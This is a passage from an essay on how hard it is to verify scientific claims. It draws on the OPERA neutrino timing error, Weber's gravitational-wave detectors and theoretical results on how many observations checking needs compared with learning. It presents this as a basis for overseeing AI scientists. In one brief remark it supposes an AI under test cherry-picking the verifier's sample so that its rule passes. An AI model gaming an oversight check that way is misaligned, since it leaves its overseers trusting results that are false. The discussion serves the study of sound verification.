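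Suppose an experiment relies on ten independent auxiliary assumptions, each 98 per cent likely to be true. The probability that all ten hold is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The experiment therefore has a nearly one in five chance of relying on a false assumption, even though each assumption seems safe on its own. For all ten to hold with 98 per cent probability, each would have to be about 99.8 per cent likely. Even if the original assumptions depend on one another, the probability that they all hold must lie between 80 and 98 per cent.

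We can use the same numbers to estimate how far a failed prediction counts against H rather than the assumptions. For simplicity, we assume that the prediction fails exactly when H or one of the ten assumptions is false. If H was 50 per cent likely beforehand, the failure raises the probability that H is false from 50 to about 85 per cent. If H was 98 per cent likely, that probability rises from 2 to only 10 per cent. Physicists had tested relativity for a century and would have given it far better odds than that. Most of them suspected OPERA's apparatus from the start, and this calculation supports their suspicion.

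Choosing which assumption to give up is harder to formalise. Duhem said that physicists rely on "good sense" to do it, and Boyd complains, fairly, that this is too vague to show whether they choose well. Scientists also can't list all the assumptions behind an experiment the way Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem, so the false assumption may be one that nobody thought to write down.

A successful prediction has the same weakness, because two errors can cancel. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the astronomer Walter Adams claimed in 1924 to have confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed. Experimenters are also more likely to look for errors when they dislike the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment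 in Physics* (1998) describes how Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors once they got 1, the value their model predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and eventually agreed on a different value.

### Seventy-three nanoseconds

OPERA wrongly assumed that an optical fibre was properly connected. The 8.3 km fibre carried time signals from a satellite receiver on the surface to the underground clock, and the team found the bad connection in December 2011. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), it delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. This put the underground clock behind by the same amount, so every neutrino appeared to arrive 73 nanoseconds too early. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) notes that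 OPERA announced two sources of error. The other, in an oscillator, had the opposite effect and partly cancelled the first.

The team had measured the cable's delay in 2006 and again in 2007, by two different methods that gave comparable results. The assumption was true at that time and became false in August 2008, when something disturbed the connection. It stayed false for more than three years, and even an earthquake in 2009 did not change the delay. Unlike a proof accepted by a kernel, a calibration can stop being valid after it has been checked.

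Repeating the measurement with the same equipment did not expose the fault. In autumn 2011 CERN sent much shorter pulses so that the OPERA team could time neutrinos individually. This answered the doubts about the statistical fit, but the neutrinos still appeared about 60 nanoseconds early because the time signal came through the same cable. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, caught seven neutrinos during that run, and their speed was compatible with that of light. Because they came from a different detector, these seven were better evidence about the cause than thousands more from OPERA would have been.

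Finding the bad connection did not quite settle the matter, because it showed the state of the cable only in December 2011, while the disputed data went back to 2009. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found a way to reconstruct the connection's history. Cosmic rays produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron, which occasionally pass horizontally through the mountain. Some had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a third detector about 160 m away, and both detectors had recorded the time. The difference between the two times should have stayed the same from year to year.

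The team compared the period from August 2008 to December 2011 with the months before and after it, and found that OPERA's times had shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds. The method needed neither the neutrino beam nor the distance to CERN, so it avoided most of the assumptions in the original measurement. But it had its own assumptions. To show that OPERA's clock had shifted rather than LVD's, the team assumed that LVD's three separate clocks had stayed synchronized.

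The check was possible only because both detectors had been recording muons for years for other reasons. About two usable muons arrived each week, and the time differences scattered by about 74 nanoseconds, as much as the shift itself, so the team needed 306 muons from about 1,200 days of data. Anyone who had started collecting muons after the announcement would have needed years to reach the same precision.

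After the corrections, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with travel at the speed of light. The loose connection gave a short certificate that the original measurement was wrong, much like the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts. But no similar certificate could have shown in 2011 that OPERA's apparatus had no faults.

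### Weber's bars

Physicists could judge OPERA's timing because they knew a great deal about clocks and cables and had a good idea of how fast neutrinos should go. Judging a measurement is harder when nobody has detected the phenomenon before and physicists disagree about what a working detector should show.

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar hung from a wire in a vacuum, with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. To exclude local disturbances, he looked for vibrations that occurred at the same time in two bars far apart. He then shifted one bar's record in time relative to the other's to estimate how many coincidences would occur by chance. Time's *Far-Out Waves* reported that he had recorded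 200 bursts in six months and had convinced many doubters.

Joseph Weber reported detecting about 1,000 times more gravitational waves than physicists expected from general relativity, as Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

The sociologist Harry Collins was interviewing these physicists in 1972. He had previously studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, where success was unmistakable because a working laser's beam made concrete smoke. In *My Eureka Moment*, Collins (2010) describes how he realised, while driving through Nevada, that gravitational-wave detectors had no such clear sign of success. Physicists need a good detector to know whether detectable waves reach the Earth, but to know whether a detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the right result. The right result is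 a signal if the waves are there and no signal if they are not, which is what the detector was supposed to find out. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

If he is right, the six failures did not by themselves refute Weber, since the other groups might have built poor detectors. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's argument, notes that Weber criticised all six experiments and that Weber's own critics found fault with five. Physicists told Collins in interviews that they judged one another's results partly by things like reputation, university size and even nationality. Collins concluded that scientific criteria alone could not settle the dispute, and that one group's unusually forceful publication had been the deciding factor. Feiten rightly objects that the physicists' use of unscientific criteria doesn't show that they lacked scientific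 ones.

### Breaking the circle

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher at the University of Colorado, thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. The most important came from *calibration*, which means testing an instrument with a substitute signal whose presence nobody disputes. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bar detectors and detected them. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses using Weber's method of analysis. So physicists could compare the detectors without first agreeing on whether gravitational waves were arriving.

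The critics also exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's analyses. They tried Weber's method on their own data in case their usual method was missing the waves, and still found nothing. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were actually recorded four hours apart.

The four-hour error is perhaps the most damaging item on the list because it doesn't depend on a substitute signal. If a method finds "simultaneous" vibrations in records from different times, it is picking up something other than waves that hit both bars at once. A physicist can see this without knowing whether gravitational waves exist or how strong they are.

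Weber's critics also suspected him of adjusting the threshold for a signal to get the largest effect. Two of them, Richard Garwin and James Levine, showed in a computer simulation that this procedure could create a signal from noise. Weber denied the accusation and published results for a range of thresholds. An experimenter who tries many analyses and reports the best one can be deceived by the procedure itself. This can happen even though nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, which King (2026) counts as an advantage of science in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

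Collins replied that calibration need not have ended the argument, because one can dispute whether the substitute signal behaves like a gravitational wave. An electrical pulse applied to one end of a bar may not have the same effect as a wave that acts on the whole bar. Weber weakened his position by agreeing to the test, and could have defended it for longer if he had refused.

This is a good point about logic, but each defence of Weber's claim was a new empirical claim that other physicists could test. Weber suggested that real gravitational waves came in longer pulses, which his method detected better. The physicist Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none. Weber had also suggested that the detector bars stored energy which a weak wave could release, making them more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever's group fed pulses too weak to detect into its bar for two months,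 and none became detectable.

By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's results, though he defended them until his death in 2000. Franklin's reply succeeds against the strong version of the regress, in which nobody can judge a detector except by the disputed result. It does not make the judgment conclusive, and Franklin doesn't claim that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which he co-wrote, lists strategies such as calibration, independent confirmation and the elimination of other explanations, and says that no combination of them guarantees a correct result.

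Boyd seems to give the best account of why the circle is not vicious. Calibration relies on earlier procedures, which rely on still earlier ones, until physicists reach assumptions that they accept provisionally and can revise if later results conflict with them. Anyone checking a result therefore relies on a long history of other people's measurements. Calibration works well for a thermometer but less well for a new phenomenon, where it is hardest to know which substitute signal would be suitable. Franklin calls the Weber case untypical in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, because in most experiments the substitute is clearly adequate.

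Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that calibration and measurement are interrelated at the collider. He concludes that Franklin's account needs some revision, but that the experimenter's regress does not follow. So anyone who checks a claim from the collider, one of Christiano's examples of easy verification, has to accept a large body of calibration work along with the data.

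Collins and Franklin have since come to agree on more. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins write that they no longer differ over deep principles of knowledge, though they still disagree about historical method and about what the physicists intended. Both now agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component.

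### Axioms and smoking concrete

The contrast with mathematics is easy to exaggerate. A proof assistant's kernel also checks a conclusion relative to premises, and people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. So one might say that mathematicians and physicists both reason from assumptions that nobody can prove, and that physicists have more of them.

But the number and kind of assumptions matter. Almost every theorem in Lean relies on the same few axioms, whereas OPERA's assumptions included one about a particular plug, which no other experiment had tested. Cornelio and colleagues add that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. A physicist could write OPERA's 2011 argument in Lean, with the cable delay as a premise, and the kernel would accept it, but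 this would confirm only that neutrinos outran light if the premises held.

A better objection to the contrast is that some empirical claims need very little of this apparatus. One is the claim that the design of Collins's laser produces a powerful beam. This is an existence claim, and Popper's asymmetry is reversed for existence claims, because one instance proves them and no finite search refutes them. Building the laser was hard even for people with the published circuit diagrams, and laboratories usually succeeded only after visiting one that already had a working laser. But they could check that it worked by firing it at a piece of concrete. Verification was easy and reliable here, and far easier than generation.

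The laser was easier to check than Weber's claim because sceptics and believers agreed in advance on what a working laser would do, and they could see it happen without trusting a delicate instrument. Logical form doesn't explain the difference, since both were existence claims. Seeing the smoke verified only that the device worked, and verifying a theory of *why* it worked would need the longer chain.

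Most of the claims that people hope to get from AI scientists are harder to verify than mathematical proofs. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that discovery in the natural sciences depends on physical verification that is "slow, partial, and itself requires interpretation". A proof assistant needs seconds, but an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation for a new material takes hours and only indirectly indicates whether the material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result. For example, a high conductivity reading for a solid battery electrolyte may come from the shape of the sample rather than from the material.

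"Slow" is the least general of their three complaints, as the smoking concrete shows. The need for interpretation is much harder to escape, and it can lead checkers to reject true results as well as accept false ones. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. But crystals can be ordered without repeating regularly, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after his observation. The reasoning that favoured relativity over OPERA's clock would have led checkers to wrongly blame his measurement.

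## How many observations checking needs compared with discovery

Even an overseer who trusts every instrument has to decide how many observations to make before accepting a claim. Theoretical computer scientists have worked out this number for several kinds of claim. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) pose a version of the P versus NP question for data, asking whether it is harder to learn something from data than to verify what somebody else has learned. They measure difficulty mainly by the number of observations each task takes.

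The setting has two parties, an untrusted *prover* who makes a claim and a *verifier* who checks it. Both draw observations from the same population, but the verifier is limited to fewer, and the two may exchange messages. A protocol is *complete* if an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is *sound* if no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than some small probability δ, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and chooses its messages to deceive. So δ is an upper bound on f, the pass rate of false claims, even when the source selects for passing.

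### Rules for reading a blood test

Suppose a laboratory measures the level x of a protein in patients' blood and wants to predict whether each patient has a certain disease (y = 1) or not (y = 0). A prediction rule h takes the level and answers 0 or 1. For a patient picked at random, its error rate is

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

A *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the laboratory is willing to consider. A simple example is the set of threshold rules, which predict disease when the level is at least some cut-off t.

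*Sample complexity* is the number of observations a task needs for a given accuracy and confidence. For learning a rule, it depends on the flexibility of the class of candidate rules, usually measured by the *VC dimension*, d. This is the largest number of points to which the rules can assign every possible combination of answers. Threshold rules, which predict disease when a measured level is above a cut-off, have d = 1. A single patient can get either answer, depending on the cut-off, but no threshold rule predicts disease for the lower of two levels and health for the higher. If the rules can predict disease in up to ten separate ranges of the level, d is 20.

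Flexible classes of rules need more data because they contain rules that fit a small sample by accident. Let d be the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. If the class contains a perfect rule, learning a rule with an error rate of at most ε takes at least on the order of d/ε observations. If it doesn't, learning a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best rule's takes on the order of d/ε² observations.

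### Fifty-nine correct predictions

Now suppose the prover offers a rule and claims that its error rate is at most 5 per cent. The verifier draws n new patients and compares the rule's predictions with their diagnoses. If the true error rate were above 5 per cent, the chance of n correct predictions in a row would be below 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. So 59 correct predictions in a row rule out an error rate above 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence takes 299, and ruling out one above a small ε takes about 3/ε.

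This calculation doesn't depend on the VC dimension, d. The rule could be a single cut-off or a neural network with billions of parameters, and the prover could have found it by insight or by luck, as long as the prover fixes it before the verifier draws the patients. Learning a rule this accurate from a class with d = 1,000 takes on the order of 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 observations, and d has no upper limit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the gap between learning and checking a separation "of unbounded magnitude". Among empirical claims, a claim about the accuracy of a fixed rule is the closest to the factors of 8051 in how much easier it is to check than to discover.

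A verifier who insists on a perfect score will often reject good rules. A rule with a true error rate of 1 per cent gets all 59 patients right only 55 per cent of the time. If the verifier draws 93 patients and allows one mistake, rules with error rates above 5 per cent still pass less than 5 per cent of the time, while the 1 per cent rule passes 76 per cent of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues use a version that tolerates more mistakes and needs on the order of 1/ε² observations, which is still independent of d.

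The guarantee covers only the rule's average performance across patients. A rule that gives a fatal answer for one patient in 10,000 will pass the 59-patient test more than 99 per cent of the time, and ruling out failures that rare takes about 30,000 patients. This example quantifies Wentworth's worry about the one property that is hard to verify.

### The best rule in the class

Many scientific claims are comparative. A prover might say that its rule errs for 15 per cent of patients and that no rule in the class does much better. The verifier can check the 15 per cent cheaply. But an error rate of 15 per cent could be superb or dreadful, depending on what the other rules achieve, and there may be infinitely many of them. Formally, the verifier wants to know whether

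L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where L(H) is the lowest error rate that rules in the class H can reach. Goldwasser and colleagues call this task *PAC verification*, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning.

The prover can supply a *certificate of loss*, evidence that every rule in the class makes many mistakes. Suppose that 10 per cent of the population have the disease despite a protein level below 3, and another 10 per cent are healthy despite a level above 5. A cut-off of 3 or more misses everybody in the first group, and a lower cut-off raises a false alarm for everybody in the second. Every threshold rule therefore has an error rate of at least 10 per cent. The prover sends three numbers, and the verifier only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups.

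A certificate of this kind isn't always tight. If the best threshold rule errs for 10 per cent of patients, an honest prover can always certify that every threshold rule errs for at least 5 per cent, but sometimes can't certify a higher figure. The protocol therefore guarantees only that the accepted rule's error rate is at most twice that of the best rule, plus ε.

For a single threshold, a certificate doesn't reduce the number of observations needed, because learning one threshold already takes few. It does reduce the number when the population falls into d groups, each with its own threshold. Learning all the thresholds takes on the order of d observations, but if a prover sends a certificate for each one, the verifier can test the whole list at once with only about √d. Without a prover, even the weaker goal of coming within a factor of two takes nearly d observations.

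### Why a square root

Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that PAC verification takes at least on the order of √d/ε² observations for every class of VC dimension d. Learning takes on the order of d/ε², so verification reduces the number of observations by at most a factor on the order of √d.

To see why, suppose every patient has one of d protein levels, and the rules can give every combination of answers at those levels. In world A, half the patients at each level have the disease, so no rule beats a coin flip. In world B, the share at each level is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the verifier doesn't know which. Some rule in the class predicts the more common outcome at all d levels, so its error rate is ½ − ε. A dishonest prover in world B can offer a useless rule and claim that nothing beats a coin flip. To catch the prover, the verifier has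 to tell the two worlds apart.

One patient at each level doesn't help, because the share is as likely to be above a half as below it. The verifier needs two patients with the same level. They have the same diagnosis with probability ½ in world A, and in world B with probability

(½ + ε)² + (½ − ε)² = ½ + 2ε²

A sample of m patients contains about m²/(2d) such pairs. World B produces about ε²m²/d more matching diagnoses than world A, while the count varies by chance by about m/√(8d). The difference exceeds this variation only when m is at least on the order of √d/ε². Messages from the prover don't help, because a dishonest prover in world B can send whatever an honest one would send in world A.

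Some classes of rules reach this limit. Mutreja and Shafer gave a protocol for rules that predict disease in up to d separate ranges of the level, and its verifier uses on the order of √d/ε^2.5 observations. However, the honest prover needs a sample that grows roughly as d², whereas learning a good rule takes a sample that grows as d. This may be acceptable if the prover is an AI with a fast laboratory and the verifier is a person with a slow one, but it increases the total number of observations.

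*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduced the number of observations the verifier needs to √d/ε², which is optimal. In its protocol, the prover knows the whole population and sends a complete description of it along with the rule. The verifier uses its own sample to test whether the description is accurate enough that every rule in the class would have nearly the same error rate on it as on the real population. If so, the verifier can use the description to find out whether a better rule exists without any more observations, though this may take a great deal of computing.

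They also gave the first such protocol for rules that use several measurements at once and predict disease when the measurements fall inside any of k separate boxes. Here the saving in observations is mostly of theoretical interest. The number the verifier needs grows as k^(6/7), which is a tenth of k only when k reaches ten million, and the logarithmic factors in the bound would probably cancel even that saving.

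### When checking costs as much as learning

For other classes, the prover's help barely reduces the number of patients the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed such a class for a population with about 2d² kinds of patient, all of whom have the disease. Every rule in the class wrongly declares exactly half of the kinds healthy. The best rule is the one whose wrong half contains the rarest patients, so the verifier has to find out which kinds are rare. A sample gives almost no information about which are rare until some kind appears twice, which starts to happen after about √(2d²) patients, or on the order of d. Learning takes only a logarithmic factor more patients.

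The proof compares two populations, each containing a different half of the kinds. A sample too small to have repeats looks the same whichever population it comes from, so the verifier accepts the same rule in both cases. But the halves overlap too little for one rule to be good for both.

The paper acknowledges that, oddly, the rule "everybody has the disease" is perfect here and a handful of patients would confirm it, but it isn't in the class of rules being considered. Checking takes many observations because it insists on the best rule *of a given form*. An overseer who only needs good predictions can avoid needing so many by asking for an error rate below a fixed level and letting the prover use any rule, but this is harder for a scientist who wants to know whether the best law is linear.

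### A million combinations

Bun and colleagues use a medical example to introduce claims about patterns. Doctors record yes-or-no features of patients with a disease. In the general population, every combination of features is equally common. If the features have nothing to do with the disease, every combination is equally common among the patients too, so the claim "there is no pattern" means the patients' features follow a *uniform* distribution.

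With 20 features there are k = 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Suppose the disease affects only people with an even number of the features. No single feature or pair of features reveals this pattern. Only half of the combinations occur among patients, so two patients are twice as likely to have the same combination as they would be if there were no pattern. Among 1,000 patients, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5 without the pattern and about 1 with it, a difference too small to notice. Among 5,000 patients, the expected numbers are about 12 and 24. A verifier working alone needs on the order of √k patients, because smaller samples rarely contain a match.

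Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur showed in 2018 that even a prover who knows the truth can't reduce this number. When there is no pattern, an honest prover's messages depend only on the uniform distribution, which the verifier already knows. The verifier could therefore simulate those messages itself. If the data are uniform, the simulated prover is honest, and the verifier accepts. If they are far from uniform, the simulated prover is one of the dishonest provers that a sound protocol must withstand, and the verifier rejects. So any protocol for verifying uniformity also works without a prover, and testing uniformity without a prover takes on the order of √k observations.

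Some other claims take far fewer observations to check than to discover. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, summarize results on estimating how many different values occur in a population, how evenly they are spread (its entropy) and how far it is from uniform. Estimating any of these takes nearly k observations without help, but only about √k with an untrusted prover. An ecologist could check a claim about the number of species in a forest this way.

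### A blind tasting

Verifying that there *is* a pattern takes far fewer observations. Someone who claims that two colas taste different can prove it in a blind tasting, even to a host who can't tell them apart. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to data. For the patients, one round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin.
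2. On heads, it picks a random patient and writes down the 20 features. On tails, it invents a combination by flipping a coin for each feature.
3. It sends the combination to the prover without saying where it came from.
4. The prover guesses "patient" or "invented".
5. The verifier checks the guess against the first coin flip.

A prover who knows that every patient has an even number of features says "patient" whenever the number is even. This answer is right for every patient and about half of the invented combinations, or 75 per cent of the time. If there is no pattern, patients and invented combinations are identically distributed, and no strategy does better than 50 per cent. Over 50 rounds with a pass mark of 32, a true claim fails about 3 per cent of the time and a false one passes about 3 per cent of the time. The verifier uses about 25 patients, whether there are 20 features or 200.

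The general proof is short. Let p(S) be the share of patients whose combination lies in some set S, and u(S) the share of invented combinations that do. Any strategy without randomness amounts to choosing a set S and saying "patient" for the combinations in it, so its chance of being right is

½(1 + p(S) − u(S))

The largest possible value of p(S) − u(S) is Δ, the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. An honest prover reaches it by saying "patient" for every combination that is at least as common among patients as among invented ones. No dishonest prover can exceed ½(1 + Δ), even by choosing strategies at random. Repeating the round then distinguishes a large Δ from a small one.

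A verifier working alone would need on the order of k/log k observations to tell data that are merely close to uniform from data that are far from it. With the prover's help, the verifier needs a few dozen observations instead of tens of thousands. The argument that a prover can't help with testing uniformity doesn't apply here, because the honest prover's guesses depend on a pattern that the verifier doesn't know and so can't imitate.

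The paper also extends the method to other settings, including one with two competing provers. The extension most useful to scientists checks whether two quantities are related, such as a gene variant and a disease. The verifier draws two people and sends the prover the first person's variant with either that person's diagnosis or the second person's. If the variant and the disease are related, a knowledgeable prover can tell real pairs from mixed ones more often than by chance.

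Another extension checks that data do not fit any distribution in a given family, such as the steadily decreasing distributions. The verifier learns the best-fitting member of the family and then lets the prover show that the data differ from it. This takes few observations if the family is easy to learn. Confirming that the data do fit such a family still takes on the order of √k observations if the family includes the uniform distribution.

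Canonne and colleagues have data markets in mind, where a seller wants to prove that a dataset is interesting without giving it away. The verifier is convinced that a pattern exists without learning what it is, which a scientist may find frustrating. If the prover is willing to name the pattern, the check can need even fewer observations. Suppose the prover claims that every patient has an even number of certain features. Without a pattern, the chance that the first ten patients would all fit this claim is 1 in 1,024.

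### Four claims about the same data

| Claim | What the prover can supply | Observations the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| "This model predicts well" | The model | About 3/ε if it makes no mistakes, on the order of 1/ε² otherwise |
| "This is the best model in the class" | Evidence that the others do no better | At least on the order of √d/ε², and for some classes nearly as many as learning |
| "There is a pattern" | The pattern, or correct guesses that depend on it | A fixed number for a pattern of given strength |
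| "There is no pattern" | Nothing that helps | On the order of √k/ε² |

The table quantifies Popper's asymmetry between verifying and refuting a claim by giving the number of observations each requires. Unlike his universal laws, the claims "this is the best model" and "there is no pattern" can be verified with a finite number of observations, because they concern a fixed population and allow an error of ε.

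Checking the claim "there is no pattern" can still take impractically many observations. With 100 yes-or-no features, √k is 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion patients. Bun and colleagues show how to make checking practical by narrowing the claim to "no rule in this class picks out a group that is over-represented among the patients". The required number then depends on the VC dimension d of the class instead of on k, and d/ε² observations are always enough. Scientists who report that they found nothing usually mean a narrower claim like this, but they don't always say which class of patterns they looked for.

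### Accordions and genomes

In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues describe four kinds of study that assert a specific finding and also, openly or not, that no alternative does better. These examples answer an objection they expect from working scientists, who might see no need for PAC verification because a study usually asserts only one specific thing, such as that smoking predicts lung cancer with a certain accuracy, and that is easy to check.

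One example involves confounding variables. A study finds that accordion players get more of a certain cancer, but accordion players also tend to be older. Claiming that the accordion matters then means claiming that no rule giving more weight to age predicts the cancer better. Another example is regression, where a researcher reports the best formula of a given type. A third is a search through many hypotheses, such as a study that lists the 100 genetic variants most strongly associated with a disease, though the paper notes that this doesn't quite fit the definition of PAC verification. The last is a negative result, such as the finding that no variant on a certain chromosome is associated with the disease.

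The negative result shows how much work remains before anyone could use this. The paper represents each variant by the rule "predict disease if the person carries it" and adds two rules that give everybody the same answer. The study's finding of no association then becomes the claim that one of these constant rules is nearly the best. But suppose that 1 per cent of people have the disease, and that the risk is 3 per cent among the 10 per cent of people who carry a certain variant. Predicting disease for every carrier would be wrong for 97 per cent of them, so "nobody has it" would still be the best rule, and the check would accept the false claim that the variant has no association with the disease. Sampling equal numbers of sick and healthy people removes this particular problem, because the variant's rule would then be wrong for about 40 per cent of people and the constant rules for 50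 per cent.

The reduction in sample size may also be small. A class of N rules has a VC dimension d of at most log₂N, so for 100,000 variants d is at most 16 and √d at most 4. Leaving constants aside, verification could at best take a quarter as many people as learning. Most of the sample size comes from the factor 1/ε², which a prover's help doesn't change. If the effects change the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, that factor is a million.

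The paper states that most causes of failed replications are outside its scope, and it aims only to make some checks easier. It also notes that a check that uses a different method from the original study can be better evidence than a repeat of that study.

### Diagnoses from an untrusted laboratory

In another protocol from the same paper, the prover supplies data instead of a conclusion. Suppose blood samples are cheap but diagnosing a patient is expensive. The verifier diagnoses a few hundred patients itself, mixes their samples randomly with many undiagnosed ones, and sends them all to the prover, which returns a diagnosis for each. If the prover gets any of the known diagnoses wrong, the verifier rejects the whole batch. Otherwise it learns a rule from the full set.

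The verifier needs 4 ln(2/δ)/ε diagnoses of its own, however complex the class. When ε and δ are both 0.05, that is 296 diagnoses, and a prover who falsifies more than 1.25 per cent of the batch will escape detection less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the blood sample determines the diagnosis and that the prover can't recognize the control samples.

A similar method works when the prover can run any experiment and the verifier can only make random observations. For a broad class of functions of yes-or-no features, computer scientists believe that learning from random observations alone takes an impractical amount of computing. The verifier asks the prover to run the experiments that make learning feasible, and designs its requests so that it already knows some of the answers. This may be the paper's most practical idea for overseeing an AI that controls a laboratory.

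### A sample from the right population

All of these guarantees require the verifier to have some trustworthy observations of its own. This makes them stronger than cryptographic proofs that a computer ran the promised analysis, because those proofs can't reveal that the data were skewed. But if the AI under test also supplies the verifier's sample, the check is no longer sound, because the AI could send 59 patients for whom its rule happens to work.

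The sample must also come from the population that the claim is about. Fifty-nine patients from one hospital support a claim about that hospital's patients this year, but they don't justify the same confidence about patients in another country or about next year's patients. Adding more patients from the same hospital wouldn't fix this.

Privacy can also be an obstacle, because the blind tasting sends real patients' features to an untrusted party. Du and colleagues show that under a strict enough privacy requirement, a secret coin gives the verifier no real advantage over public random numbers in protocols with one message each way.

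The theorems also assume that each observation is accurate. A verifier who sampled new neutrinos from the OPERA experiment in the autumn of 2011 would have confirmed the rule that they always arrive early, which was true of the clock's readings but not of the neutrinos themselves.

PAC verification cannot establish causes, for a similar reason. It can compare the accordion with age as a predictor only if the study recorded age. Suppose that accordion players spend their evenings in smoky halls and the study did not record exposure to smoke. The accordion may then be the best predictor of cancer in the class, and an honest prover could demonstrate this to any verifier, even though giving up the accordion while still spending evenings in the halls would prevent no cancers.

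## Checking a study without new experiments

Most people who check a published study collect no new data. They work from the paper and, if the authors have shared them, the data and code. A person or an AI can do several checks this way, including *reproduction*, which means obtaining the reported result again from the same data (replication needs new data).

| Check | What the checker needs | Errors it can catch | Errors that pass |
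|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for consistency | The paper | Impossible averages, or a figure that contradicts the text | Any error that leaves the numbers consistent |
| Rerunning the code | The code, the data and enough computing | Results that the code doesn't produce | A bug, which gives the same wrong answer again |
| Rebuilding the analysis | The written method and the data | Bugs, and steps that the authors left out | A poor method that the authors described accurately |
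| Trying other defensible analyses | The data and knowledge of the field | A result that depends on one arbitrary choice | An error that all the analyses share |

All four checks rely on the recorded data, so they can miss bad data, such as the times from OPERA's clock, and causes that nobody recorded, such as the accordion players' smoky halls.

### An impossible average

The easiest check is arithmetic. Suppose 28 people rate a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average rating of 3.19. A total of 89 gives an average of 3.18 and a total of 90 gives 3.21, so an average of 3.19 is impossible. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, who named this the GRIM test, applied it to 71 psychology papers in 2016 and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. A program called statcheck similarly checks significance tests by recalculating each p-value from the numbers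 reported with it.

An impossible average is a short proof that something in the paper is wrong, but it doesn't show what. Somebody may have mistyped a digit, or one of the 28 people may have skipped the question.

AI agents can look for contradictions throughout a paper. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents examine thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. They found that one paper gave a space telescope's altitude as 650 km in one place and 700 km in another. In a paper about six planets orbiting the same star, they found that one planet's predicted orbital period differed from the measured one by 133 times the measurement error. This discrepancy is harmless, because the prediction treated the ratios between neighbouring planets' periods as exact fractions such as 3:2, and small departures from those ratios account for the difference.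 The agents also queried the number "1,0243", which is probably 1024³ with the superscript lost when software extracted the text.

Consistency checks can sometimes expose bad data. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest about their car's mileage if they signed an insurance form at the top instead of the bottom. In 2021 the researchers who write the blog Data Colada examined the data, which covered more than 13,000 policies, and found that the distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher. Real drivers' distances cluster around typical values. The journal retracted the paper. However, fabricated distances drawn from a realistic curve would have passed this test.

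### Rerunning 168 papers

In July 2026 SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published the results of a much more demanding check. Its agents examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7 per cent of submissions. They extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments they could and compared the results with those in the paper.

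Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims, and that the agents reproduced more than 80 per cent of the claims in only eight of those 92. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that 34 papers scored above 40 per cent and that the median score was 28 to 30 per cent.

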